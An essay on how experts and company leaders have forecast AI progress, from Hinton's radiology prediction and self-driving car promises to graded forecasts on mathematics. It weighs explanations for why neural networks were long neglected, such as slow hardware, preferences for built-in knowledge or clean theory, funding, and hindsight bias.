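In November 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2025, and demand had grown. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

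Programs did become good at finding particular problems in scans, as Hinton had forecast, but he had drawn a conclusion about radiologists' whole job from that one task. Radiologists also compare a scan with a patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

Predictions about self-driving cars went wrong in a similar way. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Elon Musk said the same year that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis by 2020.

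Ford shut its self-driving venture in 2022, and Musk missed both dates. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Urmson's forecast was therefore off by only about a year there, but it had still not come true almost everywhere else.

Company leaders have also predicted advances in general-purpose AI too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September 2026, four of them as misses. Besides Hinton's, the misses were Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones. Todd judges that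 what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its authors, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

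### Which questions people got wrong

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good school essay (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | 50% by 2026 | By 2023 |
| Folding laundry (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | 50% by early 2022 | Not by then |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | 50% by 2050 | 2025 |
| Outperforming radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | Within 5 years, perhaps 10 | Single tasks only |
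| MATH score in June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score in June 2022 (same contest) | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Altered pictures in June 2022 (same contest) | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Achieved |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 (LEAP) | 2025 | Experts 10% | September 2026 |
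| Length of software task by end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Another Millennium problem by end of 2026 (Williams) | 2026 | Superforecasters 10% | November 2026 |

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most on the 2022 questions, and specialists underestimated it less. By 2025 the two groups gave similar answers about the Millennium problems. The people who overestimated progress mostly ran companies or spoke in public, which fits the older finding that dates in published predictions are earlier than those in surveys.

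Five of the table's eleven rows are about mathematics, and a forecaster who misjudged how well language models would learn to reason would have got all five wrong, so the table contains fewer separate errors than it seems to. Some forecasts outside mathematics were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

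Accuracy depended more on the kind of task than on the forecaster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts that one author made in January 2026. By August, AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly where the forecasts had put it in making videos and organising events. Several systems had perfect scores at that summer's Olympiad, but there was no sign of one that could plan a wedding for a hundred guests. A program can practise on millions of proofs, which are either right or wrong, while planning a wedding depends on getting replies from people such as caterers.

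Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026. Political effects have been harder to predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) reviews its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as he described. He could extend good trends to predict the technology, but he had no comparable trends for how people would respond to it.

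## Why the field missed it

After 2012, forecasters at least knew which technology's progress to extrapolate. Before then, most AI researchers did not expect neural networks to matter much, and people have explained this in several ways. Computers may have been too slow and data sets too small. Researchers may have preferred methods that contained human knowledge or had a clean theory. Funders and reviewers may have shut neural networks out. Forecasters may not have known about the evidence. Or there may have been no large mistake, because neural networks were no better than competing methods at the time. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they have different implications, so they can be tested against the history.

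### Slow computers and small data sets

In 2012 Hinton said that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow and the labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Judging by AlexNet, both figures look roughly right for photographs. AlexNet trained in about six days on two gaming cards, so hardware a thousand times slower would have needed about 16 years. It was trained on 1.2 million photographs, about 130 times as many as the 9,000 in the collection Li built at Caltech.

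If this explanation is right, neural networks should have worked early on small tasks with plenty of examples, and later on other tasks, once there was enough data and computing power. Bell Labs' networks were indeed reading cheques by 1996, and the Lugano group set its record on handwritten digits in 2010, once graphics chips were available. The explanation also fits the 1960s. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grant, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" and that more money would not have changed this.

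Another cause, according to Hinton, was that researchers usually started training with connection strengths that were too small, so the error signal died out as it passed back through the layers. Researchers could have corrected this in the 1990s without more money or faster computers.

Slow computers explain why the networks failed, but not why people didn't expect them to succeed later. Growth in computing power was one of the easiest trends to forecast. If speed doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in 20 years, so a researcher in 1995 who thought computers were a thousand times too slow could have expected good results by about 2015. Moravec made a similar calculation for the whole brain, but sceptics about neural networks seldom argued this way. They treated poor local minima and overfitting as reasons to drop the method rather than wait for better machines.

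### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) suggests why so few people thought about future machines. For decades, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that it rarely paid to design anything else. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and ordinary processors could soon overtake it. Machine-learning researchers had no influence over chip design, so they came to treat hardware as fixed. An idea could then win because it suited the available machines and software, which Hooker calls winning the hardware lottery.

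Ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. This badly slows neural networks, which multiply large tables of numbers. According to Hooker, most of the unusual computers of the 1980s did not help because they were designed for logic programs. The main AI programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, also suited logic. Most people who wanted to build neural networks had to write them in lower-level languages such as C++, and good software for this became common only in the 2000s.

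Hooker gives an example of how much the choice of chip mattered. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

But suitable hardware was not enough by itself. Rosenblatt's Mark I and the special chips at Bell Labs were both made for neural networks, and neither made the approach dominant. Rival methods could use graphics chips too, and AlexNet still beat them easily. Neural networks needed luck with hardware, but they also seem to have been the better method for classifying photographs.

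It is harder to judge whether hardware held back capsule networks, a design for tracking how the parts of an object fit together that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialised chips that most researchers now use. They may be a good idea that didn't suit the available chips, or they may be a worse idea than the alternatives. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

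*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to develop methods for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available. This would have been good advice in 1995, when anyone could project roughly how fast computers would be in 2010 but few people chose their methods accordingly.

### Built-in knowledge and clean theory

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) blames AI researchers' habit of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. He says this helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes these programs. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

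He attributes the habit partly to the length of research projects. A doctoral student with four years can expect computers to become only about four times faster, not a thousand times. Adding expert knowledge can easily help more than that, so each student may choose sensibly while the field as a whole neglects the method that will eventually work best.

The ImageNet contests fit this account well, since the best error rate with hand-designed features had almost stopped falling by 2012. The symbolic AI of the 1980s fits it too. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook as saying that one of the few firm results of AI's first 20 years was that "intelligence requires knowledge". Most of Rich's colleagues took this to mean that people had to write the knowledge down. Neural networks also need knowledge, but they get most of it from examples.

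Sutton's account does not explain the popularity of support vector machines. They learn from examples by a general method, and a support vector machine trained on raw pixels has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. Machine-learning researchers preferred them largely because they were easier to use and had better theory. The preference for built-in knowledge therefore explains symbolic AI and hand-designed features in vision, but the popularity of support vector machines at NIPS is better explained by the preference for theory.

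"The Bitter Lesson" would also have been a poor guide for choosing a general method. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search and hardly at all on learning. Someone who drew Sutton's lesson from that match might well have invested in search. Sutton names both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation, but he was writing seven years after AlexNet.

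*The Bittersweet Lesson* notes that Sutton's essay has drawn both positive and negative reactions. One objection is that successful networks also contain built-in knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which builds in an assumption about images. A contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) calls machine learning "a balancing act between inductive bias and data", where inductive bias means the assumptions a designer builds in. On this view, researchers with few examples were right to build in more assumptions, and their mistake was to keep doing so when data became plentiful.

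### Closure, funding and peer review

Olazaran argues that the side with more allies and money got to decide when the 1960s dispute was over. Some of Rosenblatt's funding problems had little to do with the merits of his work. Yovits told Olazaran that Rosenblatt never got a security clearance, because he had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War. The Navy funded him anyway, but the growth of American science funding slowed from about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget then required military research money to serve a direct military need. The head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell said this had made Rosenblatt's grants melt "like summer snow".

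The other two main groups had already left neural networks by then. Widrow's group left partly because it could not train networks with several layers, and the Stanford Research Institute's group left when its funding ran out in 1966, after disappointing results. Lack of money contributed to the decline from early on, alongside the technical problems. Research survived in Europe and Japan, which also suggests that local funders mattered.

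There are better data on who resisted in the years around 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 people who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012. It scored how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers who had already been successful or belonged to established teams changed direction more slowly. After 2012, a score ten points higher was associated with a drop of nearly two percentile points in the citation rank of a person's papers.

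That penalty is small, and those who stayed close to their earlier work also published more papers, so a successful researcher had a sensible reason not to switch. The study shows which researchers were slow to adapt, but it can't show whether they were stubborn or making a reasonable career choice.

Bao and his co-authors also review studies of how institutions treat new ideas, which find that grant panels tend to mark down unusual proposals, while journals can favour unusual papers. The pattern was nearly reversed for deep learning. CIFAR funded it in 2004 and DARPA in 2009, but in 2012 LeCun still could not get his paper on learned features into CVPR. CIFAR's adviser had judged the people more than the proposal, which may have helped.

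A powerful funder can also speed up change. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with making it normal for AI teams to test their systems on the same task and data, and says this helped shift the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. Neural networks later benefited from these shared tests, although DARPA had not introduced them for that purpose.

Results had little influence until they came from a test that the community respected. Dotan and Milli (2019) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Schmidhuber's team won four computer-vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. These wins had far less effect than the ImageNet result that followed within weeks. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* that there was "a lot of stigma around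 deep learning", and that it took striking results on a widely understood test to start changing minds.

But vision researchers also had a good reason to give ImageNet more weight, since its photographs were much more varied than traffic signs or written characters. Most of them switched to deep learning within about two years of the ImageNet result. If money and reputation had been the main obstacles, the change would probably have taken longer.

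### Forecasters without the evidence

Another possibility is that the people who wrote the forecasts were not the ones who had seen the signs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates one split to 1981, when AI researchers interested in learning held the first International Workshop on Machine Learning and began to form their own community. By 2012, speech researchers at Microsoft and Google had some of the strongest evidence for deep learning, but about two-thirds of the answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey that winter came from people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI.

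This explains why surveys and general textbooks said so little about deep networks, but it explains the first period of neglect poorly. The symbolic AI pioneer Allen Newell, whom Olazaran quotes, recalled that researchers in the early 1960s "knew about each other's work and attended the same conferences". Minsky rejected the perceptron after years of arguing with its inventor.

It also doesn't explain the doubts of machine-learning researchers around 2000. Both camps went to NIPS and tested their methods on the same handwritten digits. Vapnik made his bet against neural networks while working at the laboratory that had built the best ones. Malik told Hinton what evidence would convince vision researchers. They had most of the available facts but disagreed about how to interpret them.

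People with good evidence also tended to say little about the long term. In 2004 Jackel thought that networks might learn to steer vehicles, and he was right, but he made no wider forecast. A survey that reached all the right specialists might have produced better answers about speech and vision but still not have predicted what happened to AI as a whole.

### Approaches that did not return

The sceptics may not have made a large mistake. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Histories of deep learning encourage this hindsight bias because they start from the methods that succeeded and work back to the few people who believed in them. A fairer test of the sceptics' judgment would include other approaches that had equally determined supporters.

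Douglas Lenat started Cyc in the 1980s to give computers common sense by having his staff write down everyday knowledge by hand. He thought it would take about 2,000 years of human work to encode an encyclopedia's worth, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. The money was over 200 times what CIFAR gave the neural-network researchers in their first five years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger vision did not come true.

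Japan's Fifth Generation project, also from the 1980s, set out to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum warned that it would let Japan overtake the United States, and governments in America and Europe responded with large programmes of their own. The Japanese project had generous funding and computers designed for its chosen method, logic programming, but it did not produce the AI its supporters had hoped for. Neural-network researchers complained that they lacked money and suitable hardware, but the Japanese project shows that these are not enough to make an approach succeed.

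Early commercial success would also have been a misleading sign. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC said it was saving more than $40 million a year with XCON, an expert system for configuring its machines, and a related program. This was far more impressive than a neural network monitoring a light-bulb production line. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

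Genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by altering and recombining the best ones, also had devoted supporters. So did artificial life, which Andy Clark's 1996 textbook listed alongside connectionism as one of the main approaches to AI. Researchers still use both, but neither became the basis of the leading systems. An observer in 1996 would have struggled to explain why neural networks deserved more confidence than either.

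The support vector machine revived a method that Vapnik had invented in the 1960s and that did not get wide attention for about 30 years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by the researchers Koch and Peterson that support vector machines, Bayesian networks and other methods faded quickly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow tests of accuracy, which favour methods that improve reliably with scaling.

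Dotan and Milli also point out that which method is better can depend on how much data is used to compare them, since one may do best with a few thousand examples and another with a million. Hinton has similarly distinguished noisy problems with few measurements, which suit support vector machines, from images and speech, which have more complicated structure. A researcher with a small data set in 2003 was therefore right to choose a support vector machine, but it was a mistake to assume that the ranking would stay the same as data sets grew.

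By 2011, neural networks' error rates on shared tests in several fields were falling as researchers added examples and computation, a pattern that Cyc and the Fifth Generation had not shown. This pattern was much harder to see in 2000. The claim that the field made no large error is therefore convincing for most of the second period of neglect, but weaker from about 2009.

### What a funder should have believed in 2004

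A reasonable funder needed little confidence, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that one neglected approach in ten eventually comes back. That figure is an assumption, because nobody has counted enough cases to know the real one.

A funder could also look for encouraging signs, and recent work gives some idea of how much such signs are worth. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, designed a screen for AI topics that were about to take off. It looked for new topics that were growing fast, had appeared at several conferences and were still fairly small. They applied it to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025:

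| | Topic surged | Topic did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Screen flagged it | 19 | 52 |
| Screen did not flag it | 11 | 141 |

The screen flagged 63% of the topics that surged and 27% of those that did not. A flag was therefore about 2.35 times as likely for a topic that was going to surge. Suppose that the neural networks' record on handwritten digits and their use in cheque readers were evidence of the same strength. One chance in ten is the same as odds of 1 to 9, so:

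new odds = 1/9 × 2.35 ≈ 0.26

probability of a return = 0.26 / 1.26 ≈ 21%

The funder should have expected neural networks to stay in their niche, with about one chance in five of being wrong.

Suppose CIFAR's first award of $2.5 million had one chance in ten of deciding whether the approach succeeded, if the approach was capable of returning. The chance that the money would matter was then about 2%, so the grant was worth making if success would be worth more than $2.5 million divided by 0.021, or about $120 million. Without any encouraging signs, the figure would have been $250 million. Machines that could recognise objects and understand speech would plainly be worth more than that, so a small grant was reasonable even though it would probably fail.

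The same reasoning would have supported small grants for other neglected approaches, but not giving one of them most of the AI budget. Funders also had to choose among many hopeful researchers. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran how often he had heard a researcher say "one more year, I would have done it, just one more million dollars".

The comparison with Khanbayov and Kurban's topics is loose, because a topic can triple its number of papers much more easily than it can take over a field. Their screen missed the surges in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and generative models because those topics were too old. It would have rejected neural networks in 2004 for the same reason, so a funder who looked only for new ideas would have overlooked deep learning.

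By this standard, a sceptic in 2004 who gave neural networks a one-in-five chance of succeeding was being reasonable. Vapnik's bet against neural networks was overconfident, and so was any reviewer who rejected a paper because it had "neural networks" in the title. Many researchers were probably right that neural networks were more likely to fail than succeed, but too sure of it.

### The narrowing of AI research

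Neural networks are now the dominant approach, so the same causes could work against their rivals. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers drawn from 2.5 million published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, while papers in physics and mathematics did not. Because the trend began long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021, Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI rather than to the use of language models for writing.

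Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar concentration at five leading AI conferences. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022. In 2025 there were 3,720, nearly a fifth of the total. Companies may be adding to the trend. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that research involving private companies tended to be less varied and more influential than academic research.

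Hardware may now favour transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, as it once favoured logic programs. Companies increasingly design chips for transformers, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it one piece at a time.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the narrowing is a mistake because homogeneity "kills research", and that language models have a basic flaw because their errors build up as they write. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent steps without a mistake. But a mistake need not ruin a long task if something catches it. In computer-checked mathematics, for example, a program tests each step, so a model can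 correct an error before it spoils the result.

AI has made some of its fastest progress while its research was becoming less varied, so a lack of variety can't have been the main thing holding it back. It may do more harm later, if current methods stop improving and few people still understand the alternatives. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog quote the historian Lorraine Daston, who says young scientists should know that the reigning orthodoxy "is not without alternatives".

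The low forecasts for AI mathematics need a different explanation from the doubts of 2004. Many forecasters may have judged the models by what they could do at the time and paid too little attention to how fast they were improving. A researcher comparing neural networks with support vector machines in 2003 could easily have made the same mistake. Lack of expertise explains only part of the error, since AI specialists were also too cautious. Hindsight doesn't explain it, because forecasters recorded their probabilities in advance.

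### The explanations compared

These ratings are judgements about how well each explanation fits the evidence:

| Explanation | First period of neglect | Second period of neglect | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and data were inadequate | Strong, though a training method was missing too | Strong for photographs and speech, weak for digits | Weak for the low forecasts in mathematics; chips may hold back rivals to transformers |
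| Researchers preferred built-in knowledge or clean theory | Strong: symbolic AI relied on hand-written knowledge | Strong: theory favoured support vector machines, and vision relied on hand-designed features | Weak: most researchers now accept general methods that use more computation |
| Closure, funding and peer review kept the approach out | Moderate: lack of money contributed to the decline, but so did technical failures | Moderate: they discouraged papers and students, but most vision researchers switched quickly after 2012 | Uncertain: research has narrowed, but it is unclear which good ideas have suffered |
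| Forecasters lacked the specialists' evidence | Weak: the two camps knew each other's work | Moderate for surveys and textbooks, weak for machine-learning researchers | Partial: specialists did better in 2022 but were still too cautious |
| There was no large error | Moderate: the machines had stalled, but nobody had shown that deeper networks would fail | Strong until about 2009, then weaker | Weak for mathematics, where dated forecasts were far too low |
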